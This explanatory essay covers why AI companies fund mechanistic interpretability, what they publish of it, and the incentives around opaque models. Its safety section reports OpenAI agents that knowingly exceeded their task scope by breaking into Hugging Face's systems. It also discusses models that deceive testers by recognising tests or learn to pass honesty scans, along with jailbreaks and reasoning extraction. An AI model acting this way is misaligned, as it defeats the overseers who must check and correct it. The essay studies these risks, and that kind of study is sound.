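# Why AI developers do or do not invest in mechanistic interpretability, and what they publish of it

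## What interpretability research is, and who can do it on a frontier model

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal representations and computations. A neural network is a very large set of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable connections. The models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks that take in text and produce more text, a fragment at a time. The companies that build them choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure. Training then automatically adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that developers need only design this process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

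In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the "interpretability gap" as the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. Companies sell frontier models (the most capable models at the time of their release) despite this gap, and they differ in how much they spend to close it and how much they share of the results.

The phrase "black box" covers two problems that people often confuse. The first is that nobody, including the developer, fully understands how the model produces its answers. An engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, can print out every number in the model and still not find the reason for a given answer. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes the strategies its models learn as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". The second problem is a lack of access,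 which affects only outsiders. Customers send text in and get text back, while the numbers stay on the company's servers. Black-box deployment involves both problems, since users see only inputs and outputs and the developer cannot fully explain how one leads to the other.

Lack of access and lack of knowledge have different remedies. A company could quickly end the access problem by releasing its model for download, but the people who downloaded it would understand it about as poorly as the company does. Spending on research addresses the lack of knowledge, and publication determines who else learns the findings.

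### Looking inside: the Dallas example

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay fixed when somebody uses the model. Its activations are the numbers it computes from the weights and a particular piece of text, and they change with every word. Anyone with a copy of the model can read both exactly, but it is difficult to say what they mean.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, illustrates the work by describing what happens inside a model that has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have reached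 that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or by reproducing the ending of a similar sentence from its training, and the output alone doesn't show which.

Most concepts have no single neuron that becomes active whenever they come up, so researchers usually can't find a concept such as Texas by looking for its neuron. They explain this by superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. In a simplified example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons make only three pairs, but ten thousand make almost 50 million. Because each neuron is part of many pairs, an observer can learn very little from neuron 1 alone. A pattern of internal activity that stands for a concept is called a feature.

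A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding features. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the model's activations as a few active features at a time. If *a* is the list of activations and *f* the much longer list of features, training looks for an *f* and a dictionary *D* that make |*a* − *Df*|² + λ·Σ|*fᵢ*| as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets how heavily. Researchers then read the passages of text that activate each feature and give it a label. With this method Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, though Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. (On practical tasks such as lie detection, sparse autoencoders have generally not beaten simpler methods.)

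One of the simpler methods is the linear probe, a classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property. To build a Texas probe, a researcher collects activations *a* from texts that involve Texas and from texts that do not, then fits a direction *w* so that the product *w·a* is high for the first group and low for the second. The probe takes little compute to train and is often accurate. But a high score on the Dallas prompt would show only that the activations contain information about Texas, which the model might not use.

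Steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding to or subtracting from its internal activations, helps test whether the model uses a feature. The researcher replaces an activation *a* with *a* + α*v*, where *v* is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the change. Anthropic once turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

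A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out a step of computation. Lindsey and colleagues looked for one in the Dallas study, using a cross-layer transcoder. This is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, but it imitates the computation of the model's neurons instead of re-describing their activity. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method. The transcoder, which has 30 million features, replaces part of the original network to make a more readable "replacement model". From this the researchers drew a graph of which features influenced which others on the Dallas prompt, pruned it, and grouped the remaining features by hand under labels such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The resulting graph contained the two-step route.

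The graph still described the substitute, so they tested it on the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model produced words that were not capitals. They then used a prompt about Oakland to find the California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California features in their place, the model answered "Sacramento".

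That last result is hard to explain without an internal Texas step. However, Amodei's short version simplifies the experiment. The two-step route in Claude 3.5 Haiku runs alongside a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, and the method does not replace attention, the part of the network that moves information between words. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are the successes. So the study establishes that one mechanism exists on one prompt in one model, but it gives much less reason to think that anyone could explain the rest of the model in the same way.

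### What each kind of access allows

The terms for different kinds of access come largely from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). Black-box access lets people send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access covers weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in any number would alter the output), and the ability to train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers the model's history and surroundings, including training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

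A paying customer has black-box access. On the Dallas prompt, the customer can vary the city, rephrase the question a thousand times and count the errors, but can't reliably tell from the results whether the model reasoned in two steps or memorised the ending. The customer can also ask the model how it reached its answer, but the same unexplained process produces that explanation. Casper and colleagues hold that neither black-box nor ordinary grey-box access permits mechanistic interpretability. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) gives a slightly milder assessment, that output probabilities allow some limited interpretability work.

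When a model has open weights, meaning anyone can download and inspect its trained parameters, a university group can repeat every step of the Dallas experiment on it, from the feature search to the California swap. To find out how the model learned the Texas step, the group would also need the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Most developers of leading open models publish the final weights without intermediate checkpoints, according to *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024). The exceptions are mostly models built for research, such as *Pythia* (2023), a family of language models with public training data, saved checkpoints, and a record of exactly which data each checkpoint had seen. Its developers chose consistency across the family over the best performance from each model.

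| Question about the Dallas prompt | Paid interface | Open weights | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the model answer "Austin"? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does an internal "Texas" step carry the answer? | No | Yes, for that model | Yes |
| When in training did the step appear? | No | Only with released checkpoints | Yes, if it kept checkpoints |
| Which training documents produced it? | No | Only with released data | Open to study |
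| Would it appear again in a fresh training run? | No | Only for suites with repeated runs, such as Pythia | Only if it pays for another run |

Open weights are also of little use to a group that cannot run the model. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, although far better open models were available by then. Running the largest open models takes many processors working together and considerable engineering. NDIF was created in response, as a shared service that runs large open models for outside researchers.

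A developer could let outsiders examine a closed model without handing it over. Under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, researchers can run any analysis on the company's machines but cannot copy the weights. Companies have a security reason for caution. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that activations and gradients help an attacker reconstruct a model, possibly including its weights, though controlled interfaces and on-site work reduce the danger. In practice, the developer decides what access to give, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators rarely if ever received model internals or training data.

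Later that year OpenAI announced limited access for outsiders. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access can include model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, according to OpenAI's statement in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, is to analyse models' internals during training runs.

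Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and several safety researchers thought the company's new safety program fell well short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that scopes were very narrow and that assessors were shut out of the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. For interpretability, the breadth of access probably matters less than who grants it. Goodfire can now study things that no outsider could before, within a scope agreed with OpenAI.

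On a closed frontier model, only the developer and people it invites can study internal mechanisms, including the Texas step. Only they can study how a mechanism arose in training, examine a model before its release, or investigate what happened inside a deployed model when it misbehaved. Anthropic now does the last of these regularly. Outsiders can do a great deal on open models, including inventing and testing methods, but they can only guess whether their findings carry over to a closed model until someone with access checks. The models available for study are also a poor sample to generalise from, as *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges, because developers mostly built them for particular research or commercial purposes.

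### How the work spread

Researchers wondered what neural networks had learned long before the term "mechanistic interpretability" was in use. Barez and colleagues find forerunners as early as 1969 and describe a boom in probing between 2016 and 2019, when many groups tested whether they could recover grammar and sentence length from a model's activations.

The work of today's company teams goes back to Chris Olah, who began a systematic study at Google of how neural networks work internally and continued it at OpenAI. Those networks recognised images, and researchers could, for instance, find a neuron that detected cars and trace how it used signals from neurons that detected wheels lower in the picture. Olah and Amodei then left to start Anthropic with others, where they made interpretability central and applied it to language models. By 2021 they had the basic mathematics and software.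 Amodei admits that where he worked colours his account of this history. Academic groups supplied much of what the company teams built on, and the sparse autoencoder grew out of decades of earlier work in signal processing and neuroscience.

Google DeepMind has its own interpretability team, and OpenAI has interpretability researchers too. For years, the Google DeepMind and Anthropic teams pursued ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer most or all of a network. In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced a turn to pragmatic interpretability, which means using whichever internal method helps with a chosen safety task and judging it by its results on that task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the reasons. Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. It now favours research likely to affect safety work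 at once or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

The wider field spans companies, non-profit groups and universities. The review by Sharkey and colleagues had 29 authors, who came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, several non-profit groups, and universities including MIT, Northeastern, Tel Aviv and Melbourne. People also move between these organizations. Bilal Chughtai signed the review as a member of Apollo Research in January 2025, and signed the Google DeepMind team's announcement that December.

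### What counts as investment, and as publication

A developer invests in interpretability when it pays researchers, gives them computing power, funds work elsewhere or buys into start-ups. Anthropic has backed the start-up Goodfire, and OpenAI looked into buying it outright, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

Outsiders see only part of this. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists 27 authors, but readers can't tell from that how many months each person worked on the project or how many processors the experiments used. It is also unclear exactly what counts as interpretability. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into investigating misbehaviour by Claude. One accountant might classify that work as interpretability and another as ordinary safety testing,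 so even a company willing to disclose a total would first have to make some arbitrary choices.

Some interpretability research is published in academic papers, but much of the important work appears as long articles or blog posts on the companies' own sites, without formal peer review. In the more informal *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic's team shared minor findings it was unlikely to write up, and asked readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Developers and academics also release software and interactive tools. Developers report some findings in system cards, which they issue with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, describes a linear probe for signs that the model was registering a situation as a test.

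A company's unpublished findings are harder to estimate than its spending, because outsiders have nothing to count. The embedded assessments at OpenAI show some ways findings can stay inside the company. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Transluce may not share results about models that exist only within the company, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will publish two reports, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions. OpenAI may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect what it can conclude.

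## Why companies deploy models they cannot explain

An insurer can choose a model to sort claims by testing it, without learning how it works. The insurer can run the model on 3,000 old claims and count the mistakes. If there are none, a standard statistical rule of thumb puts the model's error rate on similar claims below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The insurer can then repeat the test on a rival model and compare prices.

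AI companies sell their models on test results. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced a model called o1, consists largely of test scores. On a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. The safety evidence also consisted of scores. On a difficult set of harmful prompts, a preview version of o1 answered safely 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. The announcement does not describe the circuits behind either improvement, and a buyer could compare the two models without that information.

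Outside testing also takes little work. A computer can mark thousands of answers overnight, while the Dallas study took far more work to explain one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the task easier by building small models to be readable and picking three behaviours that looked simple, but they still spent about a researcher-day on each circuit. At that rate, one person could explain a thousand behaviours in about four years, which a large company could easily afford, but a frontier model has far more behaviours and much messier circuits.

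Companies also have a commercial reason not to wait for interpretability research. In 2025 Amodei expected interpretability to become a reliable way of diagnosing advanced models within 5 to 10 years, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If those dates were right, a company that held its models back until the research caught up would have nothing new to sell for years. Its customers would move to rivals whose models were just as opaque, so the models in use would be no better understood. Amodei calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work, but he doesn't propose that Anthropic stop. He asks for more research, disclosure rules, and export controls on chips, which might give the United States enough of a lead to use some of it for interpretability.

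I think this case is strong for products whose mistakes are visible and cheap to fix.

The case for relying on tests weakens where a single mistake can do great harm. To support an error rate below one in a million, the insurer would need about 3 million trials without an error, and the result would still apply only to claims like those tested. According to Amodei, companies keep AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can set firm limits on what the models will do.

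### What closed access protects

Competition also explains why companies keep their models closed. A rival who obtained a model's weights could sell the same service without paying for the training. Keeping the weights on the company's own servers prevents that, but not distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Developers distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can use the same technique to acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

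Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These attributions are Anthropic's own, and it uses them to argue for export controls. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that the American developers are widely accused of training on other people's data without permission.

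Some of the copying was aimed at Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. A reasoning model such as o1 produces similar text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI decided to show users a summary written by the model instead of o1's full chain of thought. It said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought, for instance for signs that the model was manipulating a user.

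The monitoring argument deserves to be taken seriously. OpenAI wanted a record it could trust, so it didn't want to train the model to keep its reasoning presentable, and unfiltered reasoning may contain things a company would rather not show customers. The commercial motive is plainer. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other companies from training on the reasoning, and he was unhappy with the decision to hide it. Developers who built products on o1 paid for all the reasoning text but didn't receive even the summary, according to Asimov Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*.

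It is less clear how much companies gain by hiding a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an experiment with two copies of the same "student" model, both trained on the work of a "teacher". One copy was trained on the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other on what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After the first round of training, the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it did better with the most computing power OpenAI tested but worse with less, as OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports. The exact reasoning therefore seems to help a copyist somewhat, but the only evidence is a study by OpenAI, which wants to protect that reasoning.

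OpenAI has still protected its models' reasoning. Its automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. These safeguards don't protect ordinary answers, and people copying models have been buying logs of conversations from legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

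None of these gains depends on the developer not understanding its own model. OpenAI can read the reasoning it hides, although its case for monitoring that reasoning assumes that the text faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. Anthropic would have the same reasons to keep Claude's weights on its servers even if it understood every circuit in them. Trade secrecy therefore explains why outsiders lack access much better than it explains why developers don't understand their models.

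### Whether opacity itself makes money

A more cynical explanation is that companies profit from opacity. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes this argument about COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again after release. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs and requires an expensive licence.

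An algorithm called CORELS used Florida data to produce a competing model that fits in a few lines. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The two models were about equally accurate on that data. Rudin sees no clear way to make money from the CORELS model, because a customer who has read it no longer needs the seller.

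COMPAS seems to be secret but fairly simple, as its documentation suggests that people could follow the model if they were allowed to see it. Publishing it would therefore destroy the product. With a frontier model, an explanation would not give the product away. If somebody published a complete explanation of Claude tomorrow, customers would still need the weights and the processors to run them. (The explanation might help rivals build stronger models, which is a separate argument about publishing.)

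Rudin's evidence that simple models can match the accuracy of complex ones doesn't carry over to language models, because it applies mainly to structured data with meaningful variables, such as age and number of convictions. Nobody has found a short list of rules that can summarise a contract as well as Claude. Rudin proposes a mandate that would keep black boxes out of certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. No such model exists for general writing and coding, so the mandate wouldn't affect those uses. It could affect a bank that wanted to score loan applications with a language model, because a transparent scorecard might be just as accurate.

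Rudin's point about responsibility applies much better to language models. When a typing error in one of the 130 inputs raises a prisoner's score, the prisoner may serve extra years while the company loses nothing. A language-model developer also bears only part of the loss when a wrong answer harms someone. It can therefore be rational for the developer to sell a model before understanding it, even if other people are harmed.

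### What a legible model costs

OpenAI has tested one way to build a language model that is interpretable from the start. In an ordinary "dense" model, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to many others. Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights to zero at each step of training, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in their sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 small tests, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each test, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still pass it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well.

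The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries that information to the point where the quotation closes. A different circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model misjudge the depth, and it did. The same method also fooled dense models of similar ability. This is evidence that legibility is useful, since the researchers found the weakness by reading the circuit.

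Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, for both training and use, as a dense model of comparable ability. At that ratio, a service that costs $1 million a month to run would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Part of the gap comes from an immature training method, which they expect to improve. Much of the rest comes from hardware. AI processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, which a sparse model's scattered weights don't form. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion by other means. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for wiring, so Gao and colleagues think that such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

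*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of a sparse model's nonzero weights one at a time, which is not true of dense models. This makes sparse models more useful but no less expensive. The expense comes from one method, which OpenAI tried on small models and simple tasks, and someone may find a cheaper one. For now, a company that sold sparse models would lose its customers to competitors selling dense ones. Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse models for research instead, which a developer can fund without changing what it sells. They propose, for example, training a sparse model to mirror a frontier model on a narrow subject such as deception.

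### What a company gains from looking inside

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams ask how interpretability research affects a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. They leave the values of staff and leaders out of the analysis, partly because companies may become more driven by profit as the financial stakes grow.

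Interpretability research does little for a company's reputation with customers, who rarely notice it, but it helps with hiring because technical job candidates notice it and can judge its quality. Delaney and colleagues also consider whether the work owes more to Anthropic's history and values than to any incentive that all developers share, since Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers in their sample.

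A company that already understands its models would cope better than its rivals with a law requiring explanations. But lawmakers can hardly require explanations that nobody can produce, so a company that makes them possible may make such a law more likely. Amodei opposes compulsory inspection of models' internals for now because he thinks the methods are too immature for anyone to say what a law should require. He prefers that companies disclose how they use interpretability before a release. His position is reasonable, but it gets harder to defend as Anthropic's research improves.

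Knowing how models work should help developers design more useful ones, but this gain is indirect, and nobody can say in advance which improvements will follow. Rudin saw such a gain on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The competing algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the large improvements came when the team interpreted the results and used them to correct the data. However, her team could interpret its models right away, while an AI developer has to pay for the research first.

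Other safety work benefits companies sooner than interpretability does. Training on human ratings of a model's answers began as a safety technique and made chatbots much more helpful. Outside safety tests produce results that a company can advertise, and governments increasingly require such tests. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies also have an incentive to make their own tests too easy. A manager who cared only about profit would probably fund this training and testing before interpretability.

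### Where lenders must give reasons

In some industries, developers lose sales because they can't explain their models. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessment, where the law requires explainable decisions, which rules out models that can't be explained. He also announced that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to win business in industries that value explanations, and advised competitors who didn't like this to invest more in it themselves.

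The main American statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that changes how the government applies the act. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* does not list the duty to give reasons among the core changes, so Amodei's example probably still holds. The rule did abolish liability for "disparate impact", under which a lender could break the law with a neutral policy that had worse effects on a protected group. Using a neutral criterion now breaks the law only if the lender deliberately uses it as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic.

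This removes one reason for a lender to find out what its model has learned by accident. The effect is greatest for credit cards, personal loans and other credit that isn't secured on a home. For home loans, the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims, and the rule does not change state laws, as Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* explains.

Regulators have continued to apply some pressure since the rule took effect in July. The Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Colorado has since adopted rules extending to loan servicing and debt collection, as PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports.

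All this puts less pressure on frontier developers than it might seem to. A rejected applicant needs to know, for example, that her debts are too high for her income. A bank can get that reason from a transparent scorecard and use a language model only to read her payslips. The bank can also check for unequal approval rates using only the outputs. To sell a model for the lending decision itself, a developer would have to show that its explanations match what the model does, and Rudin points out that an explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the rest.

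### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how these incentives combine. Suppose an interpretability project costs a company 10 and returns 6 in better products. If the company publishes the findings, it gains another 5 by attracting good researchers, and each of its four rivals gains 3. If it withholds them, it gains a competitive edge worth *E*.

The company earns 6 + 5 − 10 = 1 if it publishes and 6 + *E* − 10 = *E* − 4 if it withholds. Better products alone would not justify the project, but the hiring gain makes it just worth funding. The company publishes when *E* is below 5 and withholds when it is above 5.

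Publishing is worth 1 + (4 × 3) = 13 to the five companies together. The value of withholding to the group depends on the source of the company's advantage. The advantage may be new value, such as a sale to a bank that would otherwise have bought no model, or it may be customers taken from rivals, whose losses cancel the company's gain. The table gives both extremes.

| Choice | The company | Four rivals together | All five |
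|---|---|---|---|
| No research | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Research, publish | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Research, withhold, *E* = 3 | −1 | −3 to 0 | −4 to −1 |
| Research, withhold, *E* = 8 | 4 | −8 to 0 | −4 to 4 |

With an edge of 8, the company withholds the findings and earns 3 more than it would by publishing, while the group ends up at least 9 worse off. Even if the whole edge is new value, the group does better with publication until *E* exceeds 17. So when *E* is between 5 and 17, the company withholds findings the group would want published.

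The company also turns down projects that the group would want. If *E* is below 5, it will pay at most 11 for the research, while the total benefit of published findings is 6 + 5 + 12 = 23. A project that costs 15 would leave the group 8 better off, but no single company would fund it. Each company would also prefer another to fund the research first, since a rival gains 3 from reading the findings while the company that paid for them gains only 1.

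These results are sensitive to the hiring gain. If it falls from 5 to 3, publishing leaves the company worse off by 1, and the company drops the project if its edge is below 4. Some of the hiring gain may be a loss to rivals, because a researcher who joins one company often leaves another. If all of it is, publishing is worth 8 to the group instead of 13. The calculation leaves out the public, who benefit if the findings make models safer and are harmed if they speed up the development of dangerous ones.

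A law that made lenders explain their models' decisions in detail would raise *E*, because a developer that could supply the explanations would win business from those that couldn't. If the law raised *E* from 3 to 8, a company with a hiring gain of 3 would start a project it had previously turned down and keep the findings to itself. A company with a hiring gain of 5 would have funded the project anyway, so the law would only lead it to keep the findings private instead of publishing them.

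## The case for investing heavily

The worked example counted only the companies' own gains and losses. People who want developers to spend much more on interpretability argue mainly that a powerful model that went wrong could harm everyone else, and they add that the companies would benefit too. Amodei made the best-known version of this case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025).

### Risks that come from opacity

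Amodei traces several risks to developers' inability to read a model's internal mechanisms. Training could give a model an unintended tendency to deceive people or seek power, and developers can't rule that out. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into giving help it should refuse, for instance with a biological weapon, and at present developers learn that a jailbreak exists only when somebody finds it. Amodei hopes that researchers who could see what dangerous knowledge a model holds might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. He also thinks interpretability would help people judge whether an AI system is sentient, since a developer might accidentally train a system to pretend to be fine.

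Amodei's most important argument is about deception. A deceptive model that recognised a test would behave well during it, so testers would see much the same behaviour from it as from an honest model. He compares relying on a model's outward behaviour to trying to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

Some invented numbers show the difficulty of detecting deception from behaviour. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is deceptive. An honest model would pass the behavioural tests 99% of the time and a deceptive one 95%. If the model passes, the developer should lower its estimate only to about 9.6%. Now suppose the developer also has a scan of the model's internals that clears 99% of honest models but only 20% of deceptive ones. A pass on the scan alone would lower the estimate from 10% to about 2%.

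An interpretability scan for dishonesty has its full value only if the model hasn't learned to pass it. Amodei therefore wants developers to treat interpretability like a hidden exam and be very hesitant to train a production model directly on the scan's results, because the model could learn to look honest on the scan without being honest. Checking too often is also risky, because a developer that made 20 versions of a model and released the one with the best honesty score might pick the version on which the scan failed. These risks limit the research's usefulness to a product team, which would naturally want to train away any problem the scan found.

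Amodei also expected interpretability to be the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that autonomous AI is dangerous. Some of the most striking evidence since then came instead from an agent's written reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that investigators later read one agent's reasoning, which noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, that the task was otherwise impossible and that its peers were doing it. The investigators could tell that the agent had knowingly exceeded its scope without studying the model's circuits, but only because it had written its reasoning down.

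### The race and the goal for 2027

Amodei thinks the work is urgent because AI systems may become very powerful before anyone understands how they work. He estimated that a reliable "MRI for AI" would take 5 to 10 years, which means 2030 at the earliest, and the most powerful systems could arrive years before that. He also announced Anthropic's goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

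The goal is hard to reconcile with the estimate unless detecting most problems is much easier than building the MRI. It may be, because the MRI would have to cover lying, power-seeking, weaknesses to jailbreaks, and the model's general strengths and weaknesses, while a detector would only have to flag problems. But Amodei doesn't explain how he distinguishes the two.

"Most model problems" is also vague. Nobody has a complete list of a model's problems, so the share that a method has found can't be calculated. A method that caught nine trivial faults out of ten but missed the deceptive one would fit the wording while failing at its purpose. "Reliably" leaves open how many false alarms are acceptable. If 10 models in 1,000 have a hidden flaw, and a method catches 9 of them but also flags a tenth of the sound models, 99 of its 108 alarms will be false.

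Anthropic has since published a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of safety goals with target dates. The public version of 19 October 2026, which is partly redacted, contains no goal of detecting most model problems. The May version included an alignment goal, due on 1 October, under which Anthropic would assess Claude's behaviour partly with findings from interpretability. In October Anthropic retired that goal in its current form while it considers which alignment goals work best. It reported that all its recent system cards include evidence from interpretability, but admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended.

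The shift to nearer-term work that Lindsey announced in December fits this pattern. Anthropic uses interpretability much more than it did in 2025, but its roadmap doesn't commit it to the 2027 goal. It is too early to say that the company has missed the goal, and without a definition of "most", outsiders may never be able to tell whether it has.

Amodei's view in 2025 that the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way" also looks a little early. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the mood of 2024 and 2025 as confused and miserable. Teams that mapped the features of the same model got different results. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might become active on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. The post describes the field as exciting again, after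 researchers gave up hope of a single technique that would explain everything.

Slow progress could count for or against spending more, because it leaves more work to do but makes the race harder to win. The decision depends mainly on whether extra money would speed up the research. Amodei assumes it would, and points out that a year before his essay nobody could trace a model's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it. That is good evidence that the field can move quickly, but much weaker evidence that doubling its budget would make it move faster.

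### The competitive argument

Amodei gives competitors a selfish reason to invest in interpretability, since Anthropic might otherwise have a unique commercial advantage in selling explanations. This would persuade a rival only if enough customers wanted explanations and the research produced ones they could rely on. Anthropic would also have to keep its advantage for some time instead of giving it away in its papers, and the rival would have to do better by starting its own research now than by waiting and buying what it needed later.

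Each of these is doubtful. Lenders are the obvious customers, but they can often use a transparent scorecard instead. A bank that had to justify every refusal couldn't use a tool like the graphs of Lindsey and colleagues, which gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. Anthropic publishes its methods in detail, and Amodei himself wants disclosure rules so that companies can learn from each other. Buying expertise later also seems possible. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Goodfire.

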